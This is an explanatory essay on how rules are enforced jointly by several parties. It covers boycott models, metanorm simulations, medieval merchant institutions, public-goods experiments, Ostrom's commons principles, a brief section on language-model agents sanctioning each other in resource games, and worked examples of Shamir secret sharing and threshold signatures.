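# Joint enforcement of norms: rules upheld by several parties instead of one authority

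## What it means to enforce a rule jointly

In joint enforcement, several independent parties share the work of detecting, judging and acting on breaches of a rule, and none of them can do all of it alone. Medieval merchants practised it when they collectively refused to trade with a cheat, and company officers practise it when a large cheque needs three of their signatures. It lies between enforcement by a single authority and arrangements in which anyone who notices a breach may punish it. Political scientists, economists, lawyers and cryptographers have each studied a part of it, mostly under different names.

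If five influenza laboratories agree not to try to make a bird-flu virus spread more easily between mammals, signing the agreement does little by itself. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom (1972) pointed out in *Polycentricity* that laws never enforce themselves, and that some people have to determine what the rule is, enforce it and alter it. For the five laboratories, that work comes to four tasks. Somebody must make the rule and decide what it covers, such as whether a computer model of such a virus counts. Somebody must detect breaches, by inspecting, reading purchase records or listening to a worried technician. Somebody must judge whether what came to light was a breach, and somebody must act on that judgment.

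| Task | A single regulator | Joint enforcement | Anyone may act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the rule | A ministry writes it into the licence | The five laboratories draft it and vote on changes | Custom, which each laboratory reads in its own way |
| Detecting a breach | Ministry inspectors visit | Each laboratory opens its records to two others | Whoever happens to notice |
| Judging it | A ministry official decides | A panel with one member from each laboratory decides by three votes | Whoever noticed decides |
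| Acting on it | The ministry withdraws the licence | The other four stop sending samples and sharing data | Whoever noticed publishes an accusation or cuts off dealings |

When anyone may act alone, punishment is fast and nobody can block it, but a director with a grudge has as much power as one with evidence. Under the joint arrangement, the director with a grudge must persuade two other panel members. The ministry can act quickly because it doesn't have to persuade anyone, but the rule can then be no better than the ministry's competence and honesty allow.

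Joint enforcement can leave some tasks to a single body. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast model a market with two buyers and one seller, in which a public institution announces what counts as a breach of contract but cannot punish one. Each buyer can refuse to deal with the seller for a period. The model assumes that one buyer's refusal costs the seller too little to deter a breach, but refusal by both costs enough. The institution therefore judges and the buyers punish, and none of them can uphold the rule without the others. The model is deliberately simple, but Hadfield and Weingast also point to ancient Athens, medieval Iceland and California in the Gold Rush as places where people had something recognisable as law without a central force to impose it.

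### Norms

The laboratories' agreement is a norm, meaning a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow, whether or not it is law. This expectation separates a norm from a habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) contrasts norms with tooth brushing, which people do in the morning whether or not they expect others to do the same. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Norms*, many definitions also include outside rewards and punishments. Here it is more useful to define enforcement separately, as the four tasks that make a norm hold, because everybody can acknowledge a norm that nobody upholds. The five laboratories are in this position on the day they sign.

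Calling a rule a norm does not imply that it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many norms are harmful or inefficient, and gives discrimination against women and minorities as an example. Such norms do not disappear merely because they do damage.

### Who holds the power, and where the rule comes from

"Centralised" describes how a rule is enforced and "top-down" describes where it comes from, though the terms are often paired as if one implied the other. Enforcement is centralised when one party holds the power to detect, judge and act on violations, and decentralised when several parties hold it. A rule is top-down when it comes from someone above the people it binds. In *Institutions*, the economist William Easterly uses "top-down" for the view that laws written by political leaders determine a society's institutions, and contrasts it with "bottom up". Top-down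 rules can also come from people who aren't politicians. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes that ownership determines who makes the rules in a firm.

The two properties come apart easily. A health ministry could order the five laboratories to police one another, and the five could just as well write their own rule and hire a single inspector to police them all. Real cases fill all four combinations:

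- **Top-down and centralised.** A state writes the safety rules for nuclear power, and one authority can refuse a plant its licence.
- **Top-down and partly decentralised.** Under tort law, the law by which injured people claim damages, the state decides when an injurer must pay, but nothing happens until a victim sues. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, explains why a state might want this: victims often know who hurt them, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to come forward, so the state need not spend money on finding out. Judging and compulsion stay with the courts.
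- **Bottom-up and centralised.** Farmers on a shared canal agree on turns at the water and pay one guard to watch the gates and fine anyone who cheats. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom included this possibility in her design principles for lasting commons, in which, as Garrido-Merchán restates them, punishment may come from fellow users or from officials accountable to them.
- **Bottom-up and decentralised.** Medieval merchant guilds devised their own rules, and the members themselves withdrew their trade from those who broke them.

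Vincent Ostrom combined the two questions in his definitions. In his "monocentric" system, a single office determines, enforces and alters the law and has final authority over the use of force. Its opposite is a "polycentric" system, in which many officials and bodies each have limited, fairly autonomous powers to make, enforce and change rules. Vincent Ostrom took the term "polycentric" from Michael Polanyi, and he and Elinor Ostrom brought it into common use for systems with many overlapping centres of decision.

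Polycentricity is a stronger condition than decentralisation. A ministry that opens five regional offices has decentralised its work, but it can close them again. Polycentric centres hold powers that no superior can withdraw at will. They still share an overarching set of rules, according to Aligica and Tarko's *Polycentricity*. They may also share a court, since the 1961 definition by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, quoted in Tufts University's *Polycentrism*, allows centres to turn to central mechanisms when they come into conflict. In a passage quoted by the political scientist Michael McGinnis, the three add that whether formally independent centres actually function independently is an empirical question in each case.

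A system can be polycentric without any joint enforcement. Vincent Ostrom argued that the FBI does not necessarily duplicate the services of state and local police, although their territories overlap. But each force can investigate and arrest within its own remit without asking the others, so each is a complete enforcer on its own. The American separation of powers is closer to joint enforcement because each branch of government can block the others. Polycentricity has also been hard to test. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Understanding the difficulties investigating polycentric governance*, rigorous studies of its causes or effects remain few sixty years after the concept was introduced, so calling an arrangement polycentric is poor evidence that it works.

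### Prevention and sanction

The five laboratories could uphold their norm by locking the starting strains of the virus in a freezer that none of them can open alone. This is enforcement by prevention, because no laboratory can break the norm without consent from others. They could instead let each laboratory keep its own strains, which leaves it able to break the norm, and penalize any laboratory that does. This is enforcement by sanction.

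Shavell, an economist of law, gives a fence around a reservoir as an example of prevention. A fine on a hotel that operates without sprinklers is a sanction, and the hotel owes it whether or not a fire breaks out. Tort damages are also a sanction, but they are imposed only after harm occurs. The timing matters because sanctions only deter people whom the enforcer can find and who have something to lose. In Shavell's example, a person gains 50 from an act that has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, twice the benefit, so the act is undesirable. A penalty imposed only after harm would apply one time in ten, so it would not deter anyone who owns less than 500, since a tenth of 500 is 50. A certain fine of 100 for committing the act would deter anyone who owns at least 50.

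An escaped influenza virus could do far more damage than any laboratory could pay for, so a penalty imposed after the escape is a weak deterrent. Locking the virus in a freezer may work better, but prevention can be expensive. A police officer in every car would stop most bad driving but would cost far too much. Prevention also requires somebody to know in advance which acts to block. An enforcer who cannot tell dangerous uses from harmless ones will block both, and a locked freezer could keep strains from vaccine researchers who need them.

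### Thresholds, abuse and stall

A k-of-n threshold lets any k of n named parties, and no fewer, use a power. If a freezer opens when any three of five laboratories turn their keys, the threshold is 3-of-5. Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) starts from a puzzle of this kind, in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present.

His next example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the signing key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate on every cheque is safe but inconvenient. He wrote that the standard solution requires at least three signatures.

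Any shared power can fail in two ways, through misuse or through paralysis, in which nobody can use the power when somebody should. A low threshold for agreement makes misuse easier, since a wrongdoer has fewer people to bribe or deceive. A high threshold makes paralysis more likely, since a few absences or refusals are enough to block action. Shamir warned that requiring unanimity gives each member a veto, which can bring a group of mutually suspicious people to a halt.

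When too few parties are available to act, the effect on the norm depends on what their joint power is for. If a storm cuts off three of the five laboratories, the freezer stays shut. Nobody can use its contents to break the rule, but urgent vaccine work stops too. If the laboratories instead rely on their panel, which needs three votes to cut off a violator, the same storm leaves the violator free to carry on. The harm from abuse also depends on what the power is for. Three colluding laboratories could open the freezer for the experiment they had all renounced, while three colluding panel members could ruin an innocent rival.

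### Hard cases

**A jury** makes one part of enforcement joint, the judging. Where the verdict must be unanimous, twelve jurors form a 12-of-12 threshold for conviction, so a single juror can cause a stall, known as a hung jury. Higher authorities write the criminal code, and other people search for offenders and run the prisons. Whether the system as a whole counts as joint enforcement depends on how independent its police, prosecutors and courts are of one another, which varies by country.

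A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically, for instance by releasing a buyer's payment once a courier records the delivery. Somebody still has to run the program. If it runs on one company's server, that company can halt or rewrite it, so enforcement is centralised. If it runs on a blockchain, a ledger maintained jointly by many separately owned computers, then in the usual design no single operator can change the outcome, and acting on the agreement is a joint task. Even then, one party may still judge whether the conditions have been met, because the program relies on the courier's record that the parcel arrived. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's thesis that "code is law", which Garrido-Merchán cites, fits the automatic part well but leaves open who wrote the code and who supplies the facts.

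**A lynch mob** also watches, judges and acts together, often in the name of a norm that its members share, but they don't judge independently. People in a crowd take their cue from those around them, so a hundred people may be repeating one person's accusation, and no participant's doubt can stop the rest. That makes the mob more like the free-for-all than the panel of five. Hadfield and Weingast would exclude it from legal order on related grounds, since they require an identifiable institution that defines wrongdoing, and expect that institution to be open, stable and clear. The case remains uncomfortable because independence comes in degrees. A committee whose members fear one another can meet the definition on paper and behave much like a mob.

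A price-fixing cartel meets the definition. Several firms that should be competing agree on a minimum price and monitor one another's offers. They confer on whether a member has been undercutting, and the rest punish a cheat by lowering their own prices until its gains are gone. Competition law in many countries forbids the agreement, so the firms cannot take a cheat to court and must enforce it themselves. Vincent Ostrom likewise listed organised crime among the groups that set up their own arrangements for settling disputes. The better the cartel's enforcement works, the more its customers pay, so joint enforcement can serve a bad rule as efficiently as a good one. It also burdens those who carry it out, in respectable associations as well as cartels. A price war against a cheat reduces the punishers' own revenue, so each firm would rather leave the punishment to the others.

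## Why anyone bears the cost of punishing others

In cartels, as in most groups that punish their own members, the punisher bears the burden of punishing, while the whole group benefits from the lower chance of future cheating. A threat of joint punishment deters nobody unless the people meant to carry it out have a reason to do so.

### A boycott in numbers

Suppose a wool merchant can gain 10 by cheating one of his trading partners, and trade with each partner is worth 1 to him in every period. He prefers money now to money later. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 to him today, a gain of 1 in the period after that is worth 0.81, and so on. If only the partner he cheats stops dealing with him forever, he loses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. This is less than the 10 he gains, so he cheats. If five partners would leave him for good, he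 would lose 45, so he stays honest.

Two partners would already be enough to deter him, since he would lose 18 if they left, more than the 10 he gains. If he were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.95, he would lose 19 from a single partner's boycott, which would deter him without anyone else's help. If each partner stays away for only one period, he loses just 0.9 per partner, so it takes twelve of them to outweigh his gain.

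The boycott also costs the boycotters. If each partner earns 1 a period from the merchant and cannot replace him, staying away for good costs each of them 9. The cheated partner may no longer trust him anyway, but the other four have lost nothing, and each would give up 9 over a wrong done to someone else that no boycott can undo. Since two boycotters are enough, each of the four can also reason that his absence will make no difference. If all four reason this way, only the victim leaves, and the merchant comes out ahead. Enjoying the order that punishment creates while leaving the cost of punishing rule-breakers to others is called second-order free riding.

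Punishment costs little where partners can easily buy their wool elsewhere. A punisher who competes with the accused, as AI companies do with one another, can even gain from it. That gain explains why somebody would punish, but it also makes it harder to trust that the accusation is honest.

### Punishing those who fail to punish

The group could also punish free riders. The political scientist Robert Axelrod tried this in a 1986 computer simulation, which Galan and Izquierdo later rebuilt in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005). Each of twenty agents gets one chance per round to break a norm. An agent that breaks it gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the breach can punish it, losing 2 points itself and taking 9 from the offender. Agents differ in boldness, which determines how much risk of detection they accept, and in vengefulness, the probability that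 they punish a breach they have seen. After every four rounds, the simulation makes extra copies of the most successful agents and removes the least successful.

Under these rules the norm collapses. Vengeful agents lose points each time they punish, while forgiving agents benefit from the same deterrence without that loss, so vengefulness dies out and boldness spreads. Axelrod then added a "metanorm", under which agents could also punish anyone who saw a breach and did not punish it. In all five runs of this version, each lasting 100 generations, the norm became established.

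Galan and Izquierdo ran Axelrod's simulation 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. After 100 generations the norm almost always held, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed. Once agents become timid, they break the norm only when few others are likely to notice. Few then notice if a witness lets the breach pass, so forgiving agents face almost no penalty. Vengefulness drifts downwards, and when bold agents reappear, too few others are willing to punish them. Raising the reward for a breach from 3 to 10 made the norm hold in almost all runs, because more frequent breaches exposed more of the agents who failed to punish.

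Axelrod's payoffs were also extreme. In a single round, an agent could gain 3 by breaking the norm and lose as much as 3,078 for failing to punish. When Galan and Izquierdo cut the losses from punishing non-punishers to a tenth, for both the punisher and the punished, the norm collapsed quickly. They think the smaller numbers are more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who arrives late but seldom grumble at those who didn't complain about the lateness.

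Another replication, however, broadly supported Axelrod, and norms emerged more readily in it when offenders and non-punishers faced different chances of punishment. A model by Kendal compares punishing non-punishers with rewarding punishers. Either method can sustain a population in which everybody follows and enforces the norm, depending on how common norm-followers and punishers are at the start. Metanorms may therefore be better at preserving an enforcement system than at creating one.

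Paying for enforcement in advance makes free riders easier to see. In 2010 the mathematician Karl Sigmund and three colleagues compared two kinds of punisher in an evolutionary model. Peer punishers wait for a breach and then pay to punish it themselves. Pool punishers pay into a common fund beforehand, much as villagers pay a constable's wages, so they bear a cost even when everybody behaves. Peer punishment costs nothing in that case, and it won in the model as long as second-order free riders went unpunished. Pool punishment won when the fund also penalised people who hadn't paid into it. Those people can be identified even when nobody breaks a rule, whereas a reluctant peer punisher can pass for a willing one until a breach occurs.

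### A record-keeper for merchants

Axelrod's agents punish only what they see, but a merchant in long-distance trade saw almost nothing of what his partners did elsewhere. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) treats this as the central difficulty of medieval commerce. It begins with a community in which information is free. Two honest traders each earn 1 from a deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, neither earns anything.

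Suppose every trader follows one rule, which is to cheat anyone who broke the rule in his last deal and deal honestly with everyone else. An offender regains his good name by dealing honestly with his next partner, who cheats him. Anyone who spares an offender breaks the rule himself, so his next partner cheats him. If cheating an honest partner earns 3 and the victim loses 2, nobody gains by breaking the rule as long as the discount factor is at least two-thirds. The same two traders need not meet often, but each must know whether his partner followed the rule in that partner's last deal. Milgrom and colleagues show that traders who never meet twice and know nothing of one another's past all cheat at every opportunity.

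Their remedy is a judge who keeps records but cannot compel anyone. Before a deal, a trader can pay the judge to find out whether his partner has failed to pay damages. After the deal, a victim can pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made that enquiry beforehand. In the basic version, the judge always discovers the truth. He awards damages, and if the cheat refuses to pay, he records the refusal. From then on, nobody who consults the record will trade with the cheat.

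For this to work, each trader must find it worthwhile to do four things. The table below uses the paper's harshest numerical case. An honest deal earns 1, cheating earns 7, the discount factor is 0.9, and half the value of any damages is lost before it reaches the victim, for example because the cheat has to sell land in a hurry.

| What the trader must do | What it costs him | What he loses if he doesn't |
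|---|---|---|
| Ask about his partner | A third | An honest deal worth 1 |
| Deal honestly | The extra 6 he could make by cheating | Damages that cost him 6 |
| Complain if his partner cheats | 3 | An award of which 3 reaches him |
| Pay damages against him | 6 | All his future trade, worth 6 |

The last figure comes from the same calculation as the wool merchant's. A trader in good standing keeps two-thirds of a unit per period after paying for his enquiry, and nine times that is 6. Three of the four rows balance exactly, so a slightly stronger temptation or a more expensive complaint would make the system fail.

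This arrangement avoids second-order free riding by giving each trader a selfish reason to do what is good for the community. He asks about his partner because he cannot complain otherwise, and because partners cheat traders who haven't asked. If he learns that his partner has refused to pay damages, he expects to be cheated too, so he turns the partner away to protect himself, whether or not he cares about the earlier victim. The system is also cheap to run, because as long as the threat works, nobody cheats or complains and the only cost is the enquiries.

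The traders carry out the penalty jointly, but one person does the judging and record-keeping, and he could threaten to ruin an honest trader's reputation unless he receives a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, but don't claim that it can survive all of them.

It is unclear whether medieval trade worked this way. The model draws on the Champagne fairs, international markets of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, and on the "law merchant", a body of commercial rules that merchants are supposed to have developed for themselves. Truth on the Market's review of the paper, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, mentions research that casts doubt on whether the law merchant existed as a legal code. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, the economic historians Edwards and Ogilvie found that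 public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs, and that the fairs' success and decline depended on the policies of the public authorities. Milgrom and colleagues also allowed for a local lord who appoints the judges and taxes the deals. The historical doubts don't affect the model's mathematics, but the fairs are poor evidence that merchants ever enforced contracts without a ruler's support.

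### A shared judgment of what counts as cheating

Everybody in the law merchant model agrees on what cheating is, unlike the two buyers and one seller in Hadfield and Weingast's market. A buyer who keeps no stock may regard a delivery three days late as a breach of contract, while a buyer with a full warehouse hardly notices. Neither buyer knows the other's business well enough to tell a real grievance from an invented one. The seller cannot predict the grievances either, so if the buyers threaten a boycott whenever either feels wronged, he cannot tell what conduct to avoid. The model's public institution solves this by judging conduct through reasoning that all three can follow.

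With an agreed definition, the buyers know when to boycott, but each still loses a period's trade by doing so. They have an incentive to join because refusing would end their own protection. Each buyer knows that the other will enforce the institution's judgments only while doing so serves the other's interests. If one buyer fails to join a boycott, the other buyer and the seller conclude that he has given up on the arrangement. The seller then has no reason to behave towards either buyer.

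An invented example shows how often a buyer must agree with the institution about what is wrongful for him to gain from joining a boycott. Suppose the goods are worth 10 to him and cost him 6, and a seller who fears no punishment spoils one delivery in ten. The buyer then expects to gain 3 per period from trading, so a one-period boycott costs him 3. If the institution condemned every delivery he considers spoiled, deterrence would save him 1 per period from the next period on, worth 9 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Provided he can count on the other buyer to join, he therefore gains from the boycott even if the institution shares his view of what is wrongful in only slightly more than a third of cases.

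Hadfield and Weingast use this to explain why law tends to be general, public and stable. A buyer will make a sacrifice to uphold a judgment in somebody else's favour only if the same rules are likely to protect him later. They also expect the institution to be open to new arguments, so that a buyer with an unusual business can hope it will recognise his kind of loss.

This solution assumes that one missing buyer ruins the boycott, so nobody can free ride. If thirty of fifty buyers would be enough, one absence does little harm and proves little about the other forty-nine, so each buyer has a much weaker incentive to take part. A group that relies on shared judgments alone should probably be small, or else keep a record of who took part.

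### The Maghribi traders

The most disputed historical case concerns Jewish merchants who traded around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century, and whose letters survive from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded papers. A merchant in Cairo might send goods to an agent in Sicily, who could easily misreport the sale price. Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that courts were of limited use against such agents and that the merchants relied instead on a coalition whose members told one another about dishonest agents. An agent who cheated any member could expect to lose the whole coalition's business.

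Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, rejected this. They wrote that none of the examples offered as evidence shows that such a coalition existed, and that the traders used the formal legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They accepted that some of the traders had networks of trusted associates that helped with informal enforcement.

Greif answered with counts of the surviving documents. Less than one per cent of their content concerns legal activity. They reflect thousands of relations between merchants and agents, but he found fewer than six court documents that might concern a dispute between the two. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif 2012), his published reply, maintains that a reputation shared among many merchants was particularly important to the Maghribis, while courts and reputation between pairs of merchants mattered more among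 the Genoese. The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Greif's web page about the dispute, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, says that courts and reputation generally both matter and that their relative importance depends on the setting. Goldberg (2012), drawing on letters, business accounts and courtroom testimony, likewise describes merchants who used both gossip and legal mechanisms.

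A threat that works leaves few traces, because people rarely provoke it. In the law merchant model, for example, the judge deters all cheating and never hears a case. The scarcity of recorded boycotts and lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that either threat was unimportant. Merchants may have relied on being able to sue their agents, and feared being boycotted themselves, even if both lawsuits and boycotts were rare. The Maghribi case is reasonable evidence that shared reputation helped to keep agents honest, but it doesn't show that reputation could have done so without courts.

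### Punishment in the laboratory

In 1992 Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner published an experiment on cooperation without courts, in which groups of eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. The pool paid well if everybody held back, but overuse drove its returns down. In some versions, participants could pay a fee to fine another member of the group. If players were purely selfish, none should have paid, but many did. Fining alone helped little, because the fees and fines used up what the group gained from better behaviour. Groups did best when they could discuss the problem and adopt their own system of fines.

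According to Ruan and Zhang's *AgentCity* (2026), participants in Ostrom's wider laboratory work earned 37% of the achievable amount without communication, and between 97% and 100% with repeated communication and self-imposed sanctions. Ruan and Zhang also cite her finding that people comply better with rules they have made themselves than with identical rules imposed by others.

In 2002, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would punish others when they could not benefit from it later. In their experiment, 240 students played in groups of four, and nobody met the same person twice. Each student received 20 units and could keep them or contribute to a project that paid 0.4 units to every member for each unit contributed. If all four contributed everything, each ended up with 32. A student who kept everything while the other three contributed ended up with 44,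 and the others with 24 each. Students could then pay 1 unit to take 3 from another member. Holding back all 20 units gains a student 12, so the other three members can easily cancel the gain by spending four units between them.

More than four-fifths of the students punished someone at least once, mostly people who had contributed less than average. About three-quarters of the students contributed at least 15 units in the final round with punishment, while about three-quarters contributed 5 or fewer in the final round without it. In an earlier experiment, published in 2000, the same pair found that contributions rise even closer to the maximum when groups stay together. Some people evidently punish cheats at their own expense without a metanorm or record-keeper to make them.

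People also punish those who cooperate, however. In a study published in 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in sixteen places around the world. In some cities, participants often punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Some of this was probably revenge for being punished for contributing too little. When players could punish each other, average contributions ranged from about 18 of 20 units in Boston to less than 6 in Athens. Participants punished cooperators more often where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging. Unlike the five laboratories, the game has no panel that could stop a vindictive player.

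In 2012 the philosopher Francesco Guala argued that these experiments prove less than people claim. They show that students will pay to punish when an experimenter gives them the means. But in anthropologists' accounts of small societies without rulers, he found little sign of individuals making significant sacrifices to punish wrongdoers. People there gossip about, mock and avoid an offender, which takes little sacrifice from each of them, or they agree among themselves before doing anything harsher. The experiments also rule out retaliation after the game, which in a village may be the greatest harm a punisher faces. If Guala is right, arrangements that keep the burden of punishing small for each participant matter more than a willingness to make sacrifices. The boycott in the law merchant model is one such arrangement.

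### Monitoring and small fines in the field

Elinor Ostrom's field studies point the same way. She compared irrigation systems, fisheries, forests and mountain pastures that their users had managed for themselves, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. From these she drew eight features that the lasting cases tend to share, which Garrido-Merchán restates:

1. Everybody knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
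2. The rules on use fit local conditions and match what each user has to contribute.
3. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties for breaking the rules are graduated, which means that they rise with the seriousness and context of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby.
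7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to organise.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small organisations sit inside bigger ones.

Monitoring benefits the whole group, so it has the same free-rider problem. Ostrom's irrigation cases show how a rule can make monitoring almost effortless. Where farmers take water in turns, the next in line is already waiting at the gate for his neighbour to finish. He watches without being paid because he wants his water on time, and his neighbour knows he is watching.

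Small first penalties can work among Ostrom's farmers, though a fine of 1 would not deter the wool merchant, who stood to gain 10. The farmers live beside one another for decades, and many breaches are mistakes or the result of a bad year. An offender who receives a light fine learns that others have noticed, and the rest are reassured that they are not the only ones keeping to the rules. People are also more likely to impose a light fine, because it is easier than ruining a neighbour. Harsher penalties remain in reserve for those who persist.

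The eight features describe arrangements that survived, and communities that have them often have other advantages, such as a stable population. Their presence in successful arrangements is a good reason to copy them, but it doesn't prove that they caused the success. Graduated penalties also offer little help where the first breach does all the damage, as an escaped virus might.

### Language-model agents that can sanction each other

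Researchers have begun to repeat such experiments with AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can talk and make choices in a game. Ruan and Zhang describe Dante's 2025 replication of Ostrom's common-pool experiment with five agents. The agents earned the maximum possible when they could make agreements and punish breaches, but failed when they could only talk. Ruan and Zhang call this paradoxical, since communication without sanctions greatly helped Ostrom's human groups.

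The result is useful to anyone running a group of such agents, because it suggests that their promises need penalties behind them. It is weak evidence about people, and the difference over communication shows why. A fined agent loses nothing it needs outside the game, and the agents do not have to live beside one another afterwards. Language models have also learned from text that includes a large literature on Ostrom's work, so an agent may repeat the well-known answer instead of working out what serves it best. All five agents also had the same owner, so the game left out the conflict of interest that makes enforcement hard among merchants or governments.

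Ruan and Zhang designed their own experiment to include separate owners again. Between 50 and 1,000 agents share a limited resource and write their own rules as smart contracts, and each agent's rewards and penalties pass through to the human who owns it. This is closer to the merchants' position, because someone outside the game has something to lose. It is still far from the position of states, where those who decide on a sanction and those who pay for it are often different people, and a government's own exporters may be the first to object to a boycott.

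## Dividing one power among several holders

A boycott works only if people are willing to make sacrifices for it. Guarding a divided power requires less. The laboratories' freezer opens only with three of the five keys, so each laboratory can uphold the rule by leaving its key in a drawer. Free riding does no harm as long as every laboratory does nothing, because the freezer then stays shut.

Powers such as signing an order or decrypting a file depend on a secret number called a key, and anyone who copies the key has the whole power. Cutting the key into pieces is a poor way to divide that power. If two people each hold half of a ten-digit key, either of them can find the rest by trying 100,000 possibilities instead of ten billion. Using the key also requires every piece, so cutting cannot produce a threshold such as any three of five holders.

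### Shamir's secret sharing

Shamir's 1979 paper, which contains the example of the eleven scientists and their cabinet, gives a method that solves both problems. In its simplest form, the method relies on the fact that it takes two points to fix a straight line.

Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. The dealer, who splits the key, picks a random slope from 0 to 10, say 3, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 3x. The key is the height of the line at x = 0. Each holder receives one other height: 10 at x = 1, 2 at x = 2, and 5 at x = 3.

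On any straight line, the height at 0 is twice the height at 1 minus the height at 2. Modulo 11, subtracting a number is the same as adding ten times that number, so the first two holders compute 2×10 + 10×2 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. The second and third holders use different multipliers and get 3×2 + 9×5 = 51, which also leaves a remainder of 7.

The first holder alone knows only that the line has height 10 at x = 1. Every possible key fits that:

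| If the key were | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the slope would be | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Since the dealer picked the slope at random, all eleven keys remain equally likely. The holder has learned nothing about the key, and a faster computer would not help him. This secrecy depends on using remainders. In ordinary arithmetic with a slope of zero or more, a share of 10 would reveal that the key is no greater than 10.

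For a higher threshold, the dealer uses a curve that takes more points to determine, such as a parabola for three. A k-of-n scheme uses a polynomial with k − 1 random coefficients, and the key still looks completely random to anyone with only k − 1 shares. Real systems use a prime dozens of digits long instead of 11.

The method relies on holders reporting their true shares. If the second holder reports 3 instead of 2, the sum becomes 2×10 + 10×3 = 50, which leaves a remainder of 6, and the holders cannot tell from this result that a share was false. Adding the third holder's share would reveal the error, because the three points would not lie on a line, but it would not show who lied. A fourth holder's share would identify the false one, because the three honest points would still lie on a line.

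The dealer knows the whole key before splitting it, and whoever adds up the shares knows it afterwards, so at both points one person holds all the power.

### Signing with a key that nobody holds

Cryptographers can remove both moments. To do without a dealer, three laboratories each pick a random line, say 4 + x, 9 + 6x and 5 + 7x. Each tells the first laboratory the height of its line at x = 1, the second the height at x = 2 and the third the height at x = 3, all modulo 11. The first laboratory adds 5, 4 and 1 to get 10. The second adds 6, 10 and 8 to get 2 modulo 11, and the third adds 7, 5 and 4 to get 5. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 7 + 3x. But nobody chose the key, 7, and nobody knows it unless two laboratories combine their shares. Real protocols add checks to catch a laboratory that sends out points that don't all lie on one line.

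The holders can then use the key without assembling it. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a private key, which anyone can check with a matching public key. In the BLS scheme, a computer turns the message into a number and raises that number to the power of the key. Suppose the message becomes 2, and we now keep only remainders after division by 23. With the whole key, the signature would be 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. The first holder, whose share is 10, instead computes 2¹⁰, which leaves 12, and the second computes 2² = 4. Anyone can now combine the two results by using the same multipliers as before as powers. The product 12² × 4¹⁰ leaves 13, which is the correct signature, and neither holder has revealed a share. (Powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps in this arithmetic, which is why shares modulo 11 work.) With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work back from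 a partial result to the share behind it.

In a threshold signature, one dishonest holder can spoil the result by returning a wrong number. The user can try different groups of holders until the result is right, but this becomes slow when several of them cheat. *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, by Baum, Berlips and colleagues, presents a faster test for users who send the holders many numbers at once. The user adds one more number, chosen so that all of them multiply to a value for which she already knows the right answer. If the holders' answers don't multiply to that known answer, somebody cheated, and she can find out who without sending further messages. She also disguises each number beforehand so that the holders cannot plan errors that cancel out. The test added less than 5% to the computation in the paper's trials. It assumes that the user follows the protocol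 and that fewer than half of the holders are corrupt. Baum and colleagues, who include Shamir, deployed it in a system for screening DNA orders.

A simpler arrangement gives each of five laboratories an ordinary signing key and treats an order as valid if it carries three signatures, which show who approved it. A BLS threshold signature is the same number whichever three laboratories produced it, so outsiders cannot tell which three approved a shipment they should have refused. The laboratories could keep a record of who signed, but those that colluded would have no reason to keep it honestly.

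Threshold signatures are easier to check because they need only one public key, which can stay the same when a laboratory leaves and the remaining members issue themselves new shares. With separate signatures, everyone who checks an order needs an up-to-date list of members. But removing a laboratory from that list ends its power, whereas old shares of an unchanged key still work if enough former holders kept them, and nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a share. A group that wants to hold its members to account should probably prefer separate signatures unless maintaining the list is a real burden.

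Standards for threshold schemes are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a draft call for such schemes in 2023 and a second draft in 2025. In the call, the institute asks cryptographers to submit designs for public analysis, to help it prepare later recommendations.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose each of five holders has a one-in-ten chance of being corrupt and, separately, a one-in-ten chance of being unavailable when needed. If any k of n holders can use the power together, abuse requires k corrupt holders, and a stall requires n − k + 1 missing ones, because that leaves only k − 1. For a 3-of-5 threshold, there are ten possible trios, and the chance that a given trio is corrupt while the other two holders are honest is 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.00081. Across all ten trios, the chance of exactly three corrupt holders is 0.81%, and the chances of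 four or five bring the total to about 0.9%.

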